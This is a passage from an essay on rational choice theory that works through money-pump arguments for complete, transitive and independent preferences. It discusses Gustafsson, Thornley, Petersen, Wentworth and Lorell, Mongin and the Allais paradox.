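If she declines all four offers, she keeps A for free. But at node 4 she has a gap between A and B−, so neither choice would be irrational. Declining B at node 3 might therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B, so caution requires her to accept. Node 2 is then in effect a choice between A−− and B, and she has a gap between them too. Declining at node 1 might therefore cost her $2 instead of $1, and can't get her anything she prefers to A−, so caution requires her to pay the $1.

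In Mr. S.'s upfront pump, the trading ended with every choice that backward induction recommended. But Ms. T. may decline at node 2 and go on to node 3, so the worry about trusting one's own rationality after a mistake could return. Gustafsson answers it with another proof by contradiction.

1. Suppose that Ms. T. could reach node 4 without having made a mistake. Either choice would be open to her there, so caution would make it irrational to decline at node 3. That contradicts the supposition.
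2. Suppose that she could reach node 3, but not node 4, without a mistake. She would take B at node 3, so she might choose either way at node 2. Caution would then make it irrational to decline at node 1, which is another contradiction.
3. Suppose that she could reach node 2, but not node 3, without a mistake. She would pay $2 at node 2, and at node 1 she would rather pay $1. Declining at node 1 would again be irrational.

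Declining at node 1 is therefore irrational in every case. If small differences in money do not change her preferences, the dean can add more rounds of offers before these four and charge her a large sum.

The argument uses most of the premises of the argument for Acyclicity. It doesn't need Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, because the insensitivity of gaps already supplies the soured options. It adds Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity and Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Gustafsson derives the latter from Decision-Tree Separability, Rational Decomposition, Future-Choice Independence and the Irrationality of Single Sourings. According to this last principle, it is irrational to knowingly pass up X and then take X−, even if walking away wouldn't have meant keeping X.

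### Is the caution reasonable?

Suppose that at node 3, Ms. T. thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she would take B− at node 4, and that otherwise she would keep A. Declining B then gives her a lottery with a 99.9% chance of A and a 0.1% chance of B−. Caution still requires her to take B. That would make sense if she were indifferent between A and B, because even a tiny risk of something worse can break a tie, but she has a gap between them instead. The gap remains when the research salary drops by a dollar, so it would be odd if a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a dollar closed it. It seems more likely that she also has a gap between B and the lottery, in which case neither choice is irrational.

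Gustafsson points out that his derivation assumes nothing about what Ms. T. expects to do, so it should hold even if she is certain she would keep A. He suspects that people who disagree are assuming it would be irrational for her to depart from her usual way of breaking deadlocks. That assumption conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

But the objection doesn't need that assumption. A diner may know she will order the fish even though ordering the lamb wouldn't be irrational. Similarly, Ms. T. may know she will keep A while accepting that taking B− wouldn't be irrational. If she is entitled to rely on this knowledge, one of the premises behind the demand for caution is false. Of these premises, the Irrationality of Single Sourings looks the weakest to me. Suppose that in Chang's pump she had excellent reason to expect to stop at B, and then surprised herself by taking A−. She would have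 done worse than she could have, but perhaps only because a reasonable prediction about herself turned out to be wrong.

### A policy that avoids the loss

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies to these pumps with a policy of never choosing an option you strictly disprefer to one you have already turned down. In Chang's pump, if Ms. T. exchanges A for B, she then refuses A−. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A− to B.

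Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason by backward induction. Gustafsson already assumes the last two conditions in his money pumps.

His proof considers an agent who can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. Suppose the agent moves on, and the policy then requires it to act against a preference. The policy must have ruled out one option, say Y, because Y is worse than X, and left only Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so both options are worse than X. An agent who foresaw the choice and reasoned backward would therefore have taken X, which contradicts the supposition that it moved on.

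One way to extend the proof to longer series is to have the agent choose an outcome at the start and aim for it. If there are finitely many outcomes and strict preference is transitive, there is at least one outcome to which the agent prefers no other. The agent can aim for that outcome, which stays available throughout and is never worse than anything the agent has turned down or could still choose. Mr. S. can't do this because his preferences among the three posts are cyclic, so for each post there is another he prefers.

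At node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump, the policy has Ms. T. keep A, because she has turned down B and B− is worse than B. Knowing this, she may choose either option at node 3. At node 2, she has already turned down A−, so she won't pay $2.

Node 1 is less straightforward, because she hasn't turned anything down yet. If she expects to keep A in the end, she prefers that to paying a dollar. But if she expects to take B at node 3, she has a gap between A− and B, so the policy allows her to pay a dollar that she could have kept.

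Thornley closes this loophole in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* with what he calls the Caprice Rule. An agent following it never carries out a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a better result, and it chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. The four offers can leave Ms. T. with A, A−, A−−, B or B−. The rule excludes the three soured posts, so she picks research or teaching at full pay and sticks to that choice.

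Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves general results about a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and picks one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference.

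Petersen shows that such an agent, whether she simply plans ahead or reasons by backward induction, never follows a plan that is strictly worse than another available one. This also holds under uncertainty, although his result for simple planners assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. When all the options are certain, even a short-sighted agent of this kind can't be forced into a loss. To force Ms. T. from A to A−, the dean would need a chain of exchanges that her preferences required her to make. Together with her preference for A over A−, that chain would form a cycle.

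These theorems concern agents who handle gaps differently from the agent in Gustafsson's forcing pump, which explains the apparent conflict. When Petersen's agent foresees a choice that its preferences don't settle, it works out what would follow if it later chose A or B−, then picks the best of the resulting plans. Gustafsson's agent can't rule out either choice, so it treats the possibility of B− as a reason not to continue. Petersen's theorems show that an agent with gaps can avoid dominated plans, but whether rationality allows that agent to rely on its later choices is still disputed.

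### Being allowed to follow the policy and having to

Gustafsson discusses a close relative of Thornley's policy that he calls the Conservative Approach. An agent using it follows the plan it has adopted as long as it doesn't prefer not to. Unlike other forms of resolute choice, this approach doesn't require the agent to stick to a plan against its current preferences or to change those preferences. Gustafsson accepts that the approach would block his argument for Completeness if rationality required people to follow it.

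But he doesn't think rationality requires it. Suppose that Ms. T. planned from the start to keep A, and is now at node 4. When she made her plan, she didn't prefer it to the plan that ends in B−. She presumably set that plan aside only because another one would have given her B, which is no longer available. Taking B− would make her refusal of B look foolish, but Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking B− itself.

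This is a good argument that Ms. T. isn't required to stick to her plan. If she were, whether she could rationally choose B− over A would depend on whether she had once been offered B, which Decision-Tree Separability forbids. But the argument doesn't show that sticking to the plan is wrong. By Gustafsson's own account, neither choice at node 4 is irrational.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can follow Thornley's rule and never lose a dollar or act against a preference, so the pumps give it no reason to get rid of its gaps, whether or not rationality requires the rule. That may be enough for predicting what capable agents will be like.

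The claim that gaps are irrational depends on whether Ms. T. must guard against departing from the policy even when she may follow it and knows that she will. Gustafsson's caution implies that she must. It makes sense for a dieter to leave the biscuits in the shop if he knows he would finish the packet. It is stranger to insist that he leave them there when he knows he would eat only two, because finishing the packet wouldn't be irrational. The argument against gaps is considerably weaker than the argument against cycles because it relies on what Ms. T. might do without being irrational, rather than on predictions like those about what Mr. S. would do.

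### Offers that nobody announced

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered, even when they have thought hard about the future.

Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Suppose Ms. T. thinks that if she moves to the teaching post, there is a 50% chance the dean will later offer her the research post with a dollar more (A+). If she would accept with probability p, moving gives her A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. She can compare this lottery with A. If she prefers one, she takes it, and if she doesn't, neither choice is dominated.

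If she has no idea that A+ might be on offer, she may miss it. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. She doesn't know what she missed, so the loss puts no pressure on her to change her preferences.

Part of his policy needs no foresight. If Ms. T. has moved to the teaching post and the dean unexpectedly offers her A−, she need only remember that she turned down A. But surprises can make the policy impossible to follow. Suppose the dean abolishes the teaching post without warning and lets her choose only between A− and A−−. Both are worse than the A she gave up, so either choice breaks the policy. Complete preferences wouldn't have protected her from this bad luck either.

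### The gain from completing one's preferences

Wentworth argued that an agent could have incomplete preferences without following a dominated strategy. Four years later, he and Lorell argued that such an agent would do better, even by its original preferences, if it completed them.

In one example, John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to swap it for one with a different topping. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping, so each has a veto.

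| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both would welcome the change.

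Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract made before any offers arrive. It gives John some probability of losing his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David some probability of losing his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. Removing John's veto makes anchovy more likely and removing David's makes it less likely, so some pair of probabilities leaves the expected frequency of anchovy unchanged. The contract's net effect is then to replace some mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer. Whenever the contract removes both vetoes, John and David have a complete ranking, from best to worst, of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent can always gain by completing them.

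The contract need not capture every gain. One commenter imagined that the offer of pepperoni for anchovy comes three times as often as the offer of anchovy for mushroom. To keep the balance, David would give up his veto only a third of the time. If each offer came up once, they would reach pepperoni in only one case out of three. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell had claimed only that some contract is better than none.

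Thornley's main objection is that John and David lose out because they are short-sighted, judging each offer as if it were the last. A pair following the Caprice Rule would accept anchovy whenever they could see that pepperoni was coming, so they would already have the gain the contract was meant to provide. If they couldn't see it coming, they wouldn't know they had lost anything.

That leaves the case of a far-sighted designer who chooses preferences for a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell have this case in mind, and they mention evolution and the training of AI systems as processes that might play the designer's part. Thornley grants that completing the agent's preferences may help there, but only if some money pumps are likelier than others. Suppose that an agent with a gap between A and B will face one of two pumps, each with probability 0.5. In one pump, choosing A means missing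 A+, and in the other, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of following a dominated strategy is:

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

The designer can't eliminate the chance of a dominated strategy by making the agent always choose A or always choose B. If the pump that exploits choosing A has probability 0.6 and the other has probability 0.4, always choosing B lowers the chance to 0.4. Foresight and the Caprice Rule would lower it to zero.

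Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's examples, the agent does just as well if it completes its preferences, so it has nothing against completing them. He suspects this is because small decision trees leave out most of the trades possible in a larger world. Thornley's lottery reply covers larger trees too, but he concedes that he hasn't solved the problem of indifference to completion. His rule removes the agent's incentive to fill the gaps in its preferences but gives it no reason to keep them.

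### Looking complete from outside

Another commenter suggested that the Caprice Rule gradually completes an agent's preferences. Once Ms. T. has given up A for B, she refuses A−, just as she would if she had always preferred B to A−. Thornley replied that an agent would come to act as if its preferences were complete only after choosing from a wide enough range of options, and that might take a very long time or never happen.

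Petersen, in a passage written with Eric Chen, thinks this worry confuses what an agent does with what it had to do. He describes a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. It doesn't follow that the mule preferred hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water.

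Wentworth answered that this distinction doesn't matter if we are concerned with how the agent behaves. An agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start, and from then on it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. In his view, the agent's preferences are completed all at once at the beginning.

Wentworth is right that some complete ranking will fit whatever path Ms. T. takes in a single run through a decision tree. But if we could start her afresh many times, she would sometimes choose research and sometimes teaching, and she would still do so if the research salary were a dollar lower. No single utility function would fit that pattern of choices.

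We can't restart people, but data on many people may partly make up for this. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, model consumers who have an upper and a lower utility for each option, so that some options are not comparable. They show that aggregate choice data can be enough to reject the hypothesis that every consumer has complete preferences, given a suitable instrumental variable (roughly, an outside factor unrelated to people's tastes). They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. We can't tell from this whether a particular voter has incomplete preferences, or how an agent with incomplete preferences would behave over a long series of trades.

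Petersen also considers agents who discover choices they hadn't thought possible. If these choices involve only outcomes they already knew about, their choices among the acceptable outcomes stay as arbitrary as before. If new outcomes appear, the agents can end up choosing between some options as if they had a preference, even though they have none. Suppose Ms. T. takes B over A, believing the choice is final, and the dean then offers her A−. Petersen's extended rule requires her to keep B, although she has no preference between B and A−.

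He proves a limit on how far this can go in decision trees without chance events. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but no two from different classes. Then, however many surprises come, the agent's choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. For Ms. T., the research posts form one class and the teaching posts another if no difference in pay could ever settle her choice between the two kinds of post.

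Most gaps are probably not like that. If a $30,000 pay cut would make Ms. T. choose teaching, she can compare the research post after the cut with both A and B, but she can't compare A with B. So her options don't sort into classes, and the limit doesn't apply to her. Another of Petersen's results still applies, as long as her strict and weak preferences are transitive. If she can't compare the options in front of her, and she prefers no other prospect to any of them, her choice between them stays arbitrary.

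## Testing the case for Transitivity

The pump against Mr. S. works only on a cycle in which every preference is strict, but Transitivity also forbids other patterns of preference. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who cares how her coffee tastes but not how much sugar is in it. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she can tell one from three and prefers three. She therefore likes one lump at least as much as two, and two at least as much as three, but not one at least as much as three. This violates Transitivity, although she has only one strict preference and so no strict cycle.

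In general, Transitivity is violated when X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ Z but not X ⪰ Z. If the agent can compare X with Z, she must strictly prefer Z to X. The three options then form a loop in which each of the other two relations is either a strict preference or a tie. If all three are strict, this is Mr. S.'s cycle. The other cases need a new argument.

| Pattern | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A | Mr. S. still prefers full to associate professor and associate to assistant, but now finds that the assistant's higher salary exactly makes up for the lower rank |
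| A ≻ B ~ C ~ A | The coffee drinker, with three lumps as A, one lump as B and two lumps as C |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ∥ A | A musician prefers playing the clarinet to managing an orchestra, and managing an orchestra to practising law, but can't rank the clarinet against law |

### Why the upfront pump no longer works

In the upfront pump, the agent starts with A and is offered, in turn, the chance to pay to keep it, to swap it for B, and to swap it for C. The outcome depends on the last offer, which the original Mr. S. would accept because he preferred C to A. The Mr. S. in the table is indifferent between them, so he might keep A. If he declines B at node 2, he might end up with A, which he prefers to B, or with C, which he likes less than B. His preferences don't require him to take B, so they don't require him to pay at node 1 either.

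The coffee drinker has an even clearer reason not to pay. If she turns down the cup with one lump, she will finish with three lumps or two. She likes two lumps at least as much as one and prefers three to one, so she should decline. At node 1 she should also decline to pay a cent for the three-lump cup, since she presumably likes two lumps for free at least as much as three lumps for a cent. Gustafsson calls this reasoning dominance backward induction. It rules out an option if every possible result of the alternative is at least as good as every possible result of the option, and some possible result of the alternative is better than some possible result of the option.

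### Breaking the ties with small charges

One repair is to add small charges that turn the ties into strict preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker can have one lump for free, two for 2 cents or three for 4 cents. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, so she prefers one for free to two for 2 cents. For the same reason, she prefers two for 2 cents to three for 4 cents. But if she likes three lumps enough to pay 4 cents extra for them, she also prefers three for 4 cents to one for free, which completes a cycle of strict preferences.

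A café owner can exploit this cycle with the upfront pump. The coffee drinker starts with a free one-lump cup. The owner offers to let her keep it for 1 cent, then to swap it for two lumps at 2 cents, and then for three lumps at 4 cents. She would accept the last offer, so she would take two lumps at the offer before it, and she therefore pays 1 cent at the start for a cup she already had.

For Mr. S., a single charge is enough to produce a cycle. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one by some margin, so he still prefers it with a dollar less (A− ≻ B). He is indifferent between the full and assistant professorships, so taking a dollar off the full professorship should make him prefer the assistant one (C ≻ A−). Since he also prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one (B ≻ C), his preferences form the cycle B ≻ C ≻ A− ≻ B.

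Both derivations assume that a small charge breaks a tie: if X ~ Y, and Y− is a soured version of Y that the agent likes less, then X ≻ Y−. Gustafsson calls this principle Unidimensional IP-Transitivity, where I stands for indifference and P for strict preference.

### Does the repair assume what it should prove?

The principle is a special case of Transitivity, so someone who doubts Transitivity may doubt the principle too. Gustafsson discusses a traveller who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston. She is also indifferent between the Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs her $1, though she prefers the free Boston trip to the $1 one. Like the coffee drinker, she has one strict preference and two ties, but adding a small charge to one of the tied options does not break the tie. Gustafsson admits that using the principle against her would assume the point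 at issue.

He also replies that if a small charge doesn't break a tie, the tie behaves like a preferential gap, so an exploiter can use a version of the Precaution Money Pump. If the traveller starts with the Austin trip, the exploiter can make her the same four offers that the dean made Ms. T., with Austin in place of the research post and Boston in place of the teaching post. Dominance backward induction then requires her to pay $1 for a trip she could have kept for free.

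This avoids the circularity, but it relies on the same kind of caution as the argument against gaps and faces the same objection. Thornley's policy also works for the traveller, since her strict preferences are transitive, so the souring approach is no stronger against her than the case for Completeness. It is convincing against the coffee drinker, whose ties do break when one cup costs more.

The traveller may not even violate Transitivity. If she has a gap between Austin and Boston, and another between Austin and the Boston trip at $1, her preferences are transitive but incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study arguments that infer incomplete preferences from this sort of insensitivity to small changes, and work out the conditions of rationality under which the inference holds. They also suggest that such cases raise a problem for rational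 choice only if the preferences are complete, which counts against trying to remove the problem by insisting on Completeness.

### Gambles that rotate the outcomes

Gustafsson's second repair uses three gambles instead of breaking the ties with small charges. The gambles are on three events, such as a wheel landing on each of its three colours. Exactly one of the events will happen, and each has positive probability.

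| Gamble | E1 | E2 | E3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

The argument needs a dominance principle: the agent prefers one gamble to another if the first gives an outcome at least as good in every event and a better one in some event with positive probability. Suppose that A ≻ B ⪰ C ⪰ A, which covers Mr. S.'s original cycle and the two patterns with ties. We can then compare the gambles one event at a time.

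| Comparison | E1 | E2 | E3 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G1 and G2 | A ≻ B | B ⪰ C | C ⪰ A | G1 ≻ G2 |
| G2 and G3 | B ⪰ C | C ⪰ A | A ≻ B | G2 ≻ G3 |
| G3 and G1 | C ⪰ A | A ≻ B | B ⪰ C | G3 ≻ G1 |

Each row contains the strict preference for A over B once, and nothing in the row counts against it. The agent therefore has a cycle of strict preferences over gambles, so the upfront pump works on the agent. The same argument applies to the traveller, without appealing to caution.

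Gustafsson argues that the dominance principle doesn't beg the question, because the standard counterexamples to Transitivity aren't counterexamples to dominance. The traveller can be indifferent between Austin and both Boston trips and still accept that a gamble is better if it is better in one event and never worse. Gustafsson acknowledges that the principle may seem to assume part of Independence, which he later defends with the help of Transitivity, but he replies that the usual counterexamples to dominance can be answered without Transitivity.

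But an agent with intransitive preferences has a further reason to doubt the principle. Suppose the three colours are equally likely. Each gamble then gives the coffee drinker a one-in-three chance of each cup. If she cares only about those chances, she will be indifferent between the gambles. In the expected utility theorem, they are all the same prospect, and nobody can strictly prefer a prospect to itself.

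Making the colours slightly unequal doesn't obviously help. Let E1 have a 34% chance and the other two 33% each. Compared with G2, G1 moves one percentage point of probability from one lump to three, so she prefers G1. Compared with G2, G3 moves one point from one lump to two, and compared with G3, G1 moves one point from two lumps to three. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so she may be indifferent in both cases. She then has one strict preference and two ties among the gambles, as she had among the cups.

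She can take this way out only by rejecting dominance. With equal chances, she must be indifferent between G1 and G2 even though G1 gives her a cup she prefers if E1 happens and never gives her a worse one. That is a real objection to her preferences, but it applies before anyone has made her an offer. The argument therefore rests mainly on the dominance principle, and the money pump adds little.

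### Mongin's criticism

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, criticises the version of this argument that Gustafsson published in 2010, but doesn't question the dominance principle. His milder objection is that a theorist can't stipulate that all three events have positive probability, because this depends on what the agent believes. The coffee drinker may distrust the wheel and be certain that E1 won't happen. She would then have no reason to prefer G1 to G2, which would break the cycle.

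This matters little if the aim is to find one possible situation in which the agent pays, since we can choose events that she does think possible. Her certainty also does not make her preferences over the gambles transitive. If she ignores E1, she prefers G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, but is indifferent between G1 and G2.

Mongin's main objection is that preferences between outcomes may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061). The climber doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. He will find all three climbs equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre shape. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is in fair shape, and even then he will be indifferent between Monte Rosa and each of the others.

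If the three events are his three possible levels of fitness, the gambles differ for him only when he is in fair shape. In that case, one gives him Mont Blanc, one Monte Rosa and one Gran Paradiso. He prefers the Mont Blanc gamble to the Gran Paradiso gamble and is indifferent between the Monte Rosa gamble and each of the others, so there is no strict cycle. Mongin shows that, for a pattern with a single strict preference, a suitable set of gambles exists only if there are at least three strict preferences across the events.

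Mongin makes a similar point about an earlier argument by George Schumm, in which the agent compares nine objects in three respects and has intransitive preferences in each respect. Gustafsson had objected that this argument covers only agents whose preferences have that structure. He replies that if preferences vary with events, Gustafsson's argument may need just as much structure.

The natural response is to use a coloured wheel, since the climber doesn't care about colours. Mongin answers that the states of the world must cover everything the climber is uncertain about. That gives nine states, one for each combination of colour and fitness, and a colour by itself doesn't determine which climb he prefers.

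This answer is not very convincing. If the wheel has nothing to do with the climber's fitness, learning that it stopped on red leaves him as uncertain about his fitness as before. Whatever made him prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso at the start should make him prefer it given red, blue or green. Mongin even allows that the climber's original preferences may be averages over his possible levels of fitness, and those averages would be the same for every colour. Mongin concludes that the argument is restricted in scope but "by no means invalid", and the restriction may be smaller than he thinks.

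### What the argument can do without Completeness

Both repairs also work for longer loops. Strong Acyclicity requires that if X₁ ⪰ X₂ ⪰ … ⪰ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁, so a cycle of weak preferences never contains a strict one. To turn a violation into a strict cycle, we can take a tie followed by a strict preference, such as X ~ Y ≻ Z, and sour Y slightly to get X ≻ Y− ≻ Z. Repeating this removes every tie. Alternatively, an exploiter can use n gambles over n events and rotate the outcomes as before.

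Neither method needs Completeness, because the agent already compares each option with its neighbours in the loop. Strong Acyclicity is equivalent to Transitivity if her preferences are complete, but otherwise Transitivity is stronger, since it can require her to rank options she has left unranked. The musician prefers the clarinet to management and management to law, but doesn't rank the clarinet against law. Transitivity requires her to rank the clarinet at least as high as law, while Strong Acyclicity only requires her not to prefer law to the clarinet.

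This is why Gustafsson's argument for Transitivity needs Completeness as a premise. He reports a 2005 claim by Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura that Strong Acyclicity is exactly what an agent needs to avoid money pumps. He disagrees, partly because of his own pump against gaps. Petersen's theorems give the claim some support in the case of gaps, since Petersen also requires preferences to satisfy Strong Acyclicity. The musician's preferences satisfy it, so she can follow Petersen's rule and avoid every dominated plan in the problems his theorems cover.

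### A gap between the two ends

It may still seem easy to take the musician's money. Someone could offer her a choice between the clarinet and law. She can't rank them, so she will sometimes choose law. They could then offer her the manager's job for a penny, and after that the clarinet for another penny. She would accept both offers and end up paying two pennies for the clarinet, which she could have had for free at the start.

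The money pump fails if she knows about the offers in advance. She can see that she would pay for each upgrade, so choosing law would leave her with the clarinet and two pennies less. She prefers the clarinet at full pay, so she chooses it immediately. If the upgrades come as a surprise, she can lose the two pennies, but the cause may then be her lack of information rather than her preferences.

Her behavior looks stranger if the clarinet costs a penny at the first choice, while law is free and the same upgrades follow. She pays the penny, since the alternative is to pay two. Without the upgrades, she might have taken law for free, so she is paying to avoid being offered careers that she prefers to law. Her strategy isn't dominated, though it seems irrational. The clarinet at full pay was never available, and she doesn't prefer anything she could have had, including law, to the clarinet with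 a penny less.

Gustafsson's Strict-Preference Money Pump comes closer to exploiting her. He designed it for the pattern A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A, to avoid relying on either Unidimensional IP-Transitivity or the dominance principle for gambles. It adds a slightly sweetened C+ such that B ≻ C+ ≻ C. For the musician, C+ is the law career with a small bonus. She starts as a clarinettist and gets four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

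1. Pay $1 to stay a clarinettist (A−).
2. Become a manager (B).
3. Become a lawyer with the bonus (C+).
4. Become a lawyer without the bonus (C).

At the last offer she might choose either career, so to be cautious she must accept the third. Declining it might lose her the bonus and can't get her anything she prefers to law without the bonus. She prefers management to law with the bonus, so she would accept the second offer. She also prefers the clarinet with a dollar less to management, so she pays the dollar at the first offer.

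Gustafsson doesn't need this pump against the musician, because he has already argued that gaps are irrational. But that argument and the pump rest on the same demand for caution, so the pump can't persuade anyone who rejected the demand in the case of Ms. T. The musician could decline all four offers and keep the clarinet without ever acting against a preference, provided she doesn't prefer law with the bonus to the clarinet. She pays only if she isn't entitled to rely on herself to decline the offers.

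The pump also adds less than it might seem to in the case it was designed for. If the bonus breaks Mr. S.'s tie, he prefers C+ to A and already has the strict cycle A ≻ B ≻ C+ ≻ A, so the upfront pump is enough. If the tie survives the bonus, the four offers work only with the help of caution. They don't work against the coffee drinker, because once two lumps come with a bonus, she may prefer them to one lump, and then she has no reason to accept the second offer.

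In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) discusses someone comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law who doesn't want to judge that either is at least as preferred as the other. Her preferences may be incomplete, or they may be indeterminate, in which case she ranks the careers but it is unsettled how. He argues that the money-pump argument for Transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences, but works if rationality requires complete preferences and permits indeterminate ones.

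The difference matters because indeterminate preferences leave the musician no gap to rely on. Each way of settling her ranking puts the clarinet above law, law above the clarinet, or the two level. She also prefers the clarinet to management and management to law, so putting law above the clarinet gives her a strict cycle, and putting them level gives her a loop with one tie. The repaired pumps exploit both patterns. To avoid both, she would have to rank the clarinet above law on every way of settling the matter, but then her ranking of the two would be determinate.

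## Testing the case for Independence

Completeness and Transitivity apply even to an agent who never faces risk, but Independence applies only to lotteries. It requires someone who prefers Rome to Oslo to also prefer a coin flip between Rome and a bicycle to a coin flip between Oslo and a bicycle. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* presents the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and Independence as the one that gives expected utility theory its structure. Completeness is more controversial than the essay suggests, but the most famous counterexamples to expected utility theory target Independence.

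### Allais's four lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. Suppose a game-show host draws one ball from a drum of 100 numbered balls. Four lotteries pay out as follows.

| Lottery | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

People first choose between L1, which pays $1M for certain, and L2, which gives a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between L3, an 11% chance of $1M, and L4, a 10% chance of $5M. Many choose L1 and L4. In the first choice, they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $1M for certain. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, and a prize five times as large seems worth a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower.

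No utility function fits both choices. Preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.11 × u($1M) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring L4 to L3 requires it to be smaller.

L1 and L2 differ only on balls 1–11, as do L3 and L4. On balls 12–100, L1 and L2 both pay $1M, while L3 and L4 both pay nothing. Changing this shared prize from $1M to nothing reverses the preference. The condition Gustafsson calls Independence for Constant Outcomes forbids such reversals: if XpU ≻ YpU, then not YpV ≻ XpV. In Allais's case, p is 0.11, X is $1M for certain, Y is a 10/11 chance of $5M, U is $1M and V is nothing.

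The Independence axiom in the expected utility theorem starts from a preference between X and Y, which Allais never asks for, so choosing L1 and L4 is not enough to violate it. But anyone who makes these choices does violate the axiom if they prefer either X or Y to the other. If they prefer the sure million, adding 89 losing balls to both options reverses their preference, since they choose L4 over L3. If they prefer the 10/11 chance of $5M, adding 89 balls that pay $1M reverses it, since they choose L1 over L2. Only people who are indifferent between X and Y, or have a preferential gap between them, can make these choices without violating the axiom.

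The statistician Leonard Savage reported having the common preferences himself at first, but later decided they were a mistake. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recalls Savage's comparison with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to order it with a radio, for a total of $2,228.41, because the difference seems small next to the price of the car. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage's example shows that a preference can depend on how someone looks at a choice, but persuading people who still choose L1 and L4 after seeing the table would take a different argument.

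### A contestant who pays to avoid an offer

A contestant on the show who prefers $1M for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5M, and also prefers L4 to L3, violates Independence directly. People can easily have such preferences. In a simplified version of a case from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, someone prefers $1M for certain to an even chance of $3M, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3M to a two-in-three chance of $1M.

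The forum post *Money pumping* describes an easy way to take the contestant's money if she considers each trade on its own. She starts with L3 and pays the host a penny to swap it for L4. He then draws a ball and tells her only whether it is one of balls 1–11. If it is, she now has a 10/11 chance of $5M, and she pays another penny to swap that for $1M. She ends up with either $1M less two pennies or nothing less one penny, whereas without trading she would have had the full $1M or nothing. The post calls this a weak money pump because the host can't repeat it immediately, as the lottery has already come due. It also concedes that someone who looks ahead can avoid the loss. A contestant who foresees the second swap will see no point in paying for the first.

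Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, which builds on work by the economist Peter Hammond, reverses the starting position. The contestant now starts with L4 and knows the whole procedure in advance.

1. Before the draw, the host offers to leave her alone for $1. If she pays, she keeps L4 with a dollar less whatever happens, and there are no more offers.
2. If she refuses, the host draws a ball and says whether it is one of balls 1–11. If it isn't, she gets nothing.
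3. If it is, he offers her $1M in exchange for her 10/11 chance of $5M.

She would accept the last offer, because she prefers the sure million. Refusing to pay therefore gives her an 11% chance of $1M, which is L3. Paying gives her L4 with a dollar less. She pays if she prefers L4 to L3 by more than a dollar's worth. But she could have kept L4 for free by refusing both offers, so paying leaves her a dollar worse off whichever ball comes up.

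She prefers L4 now but knows that she would later trade it away, so she pays the host not to offer her a million dollars, just as Mr. S. pays not to be offered an associate professorship.

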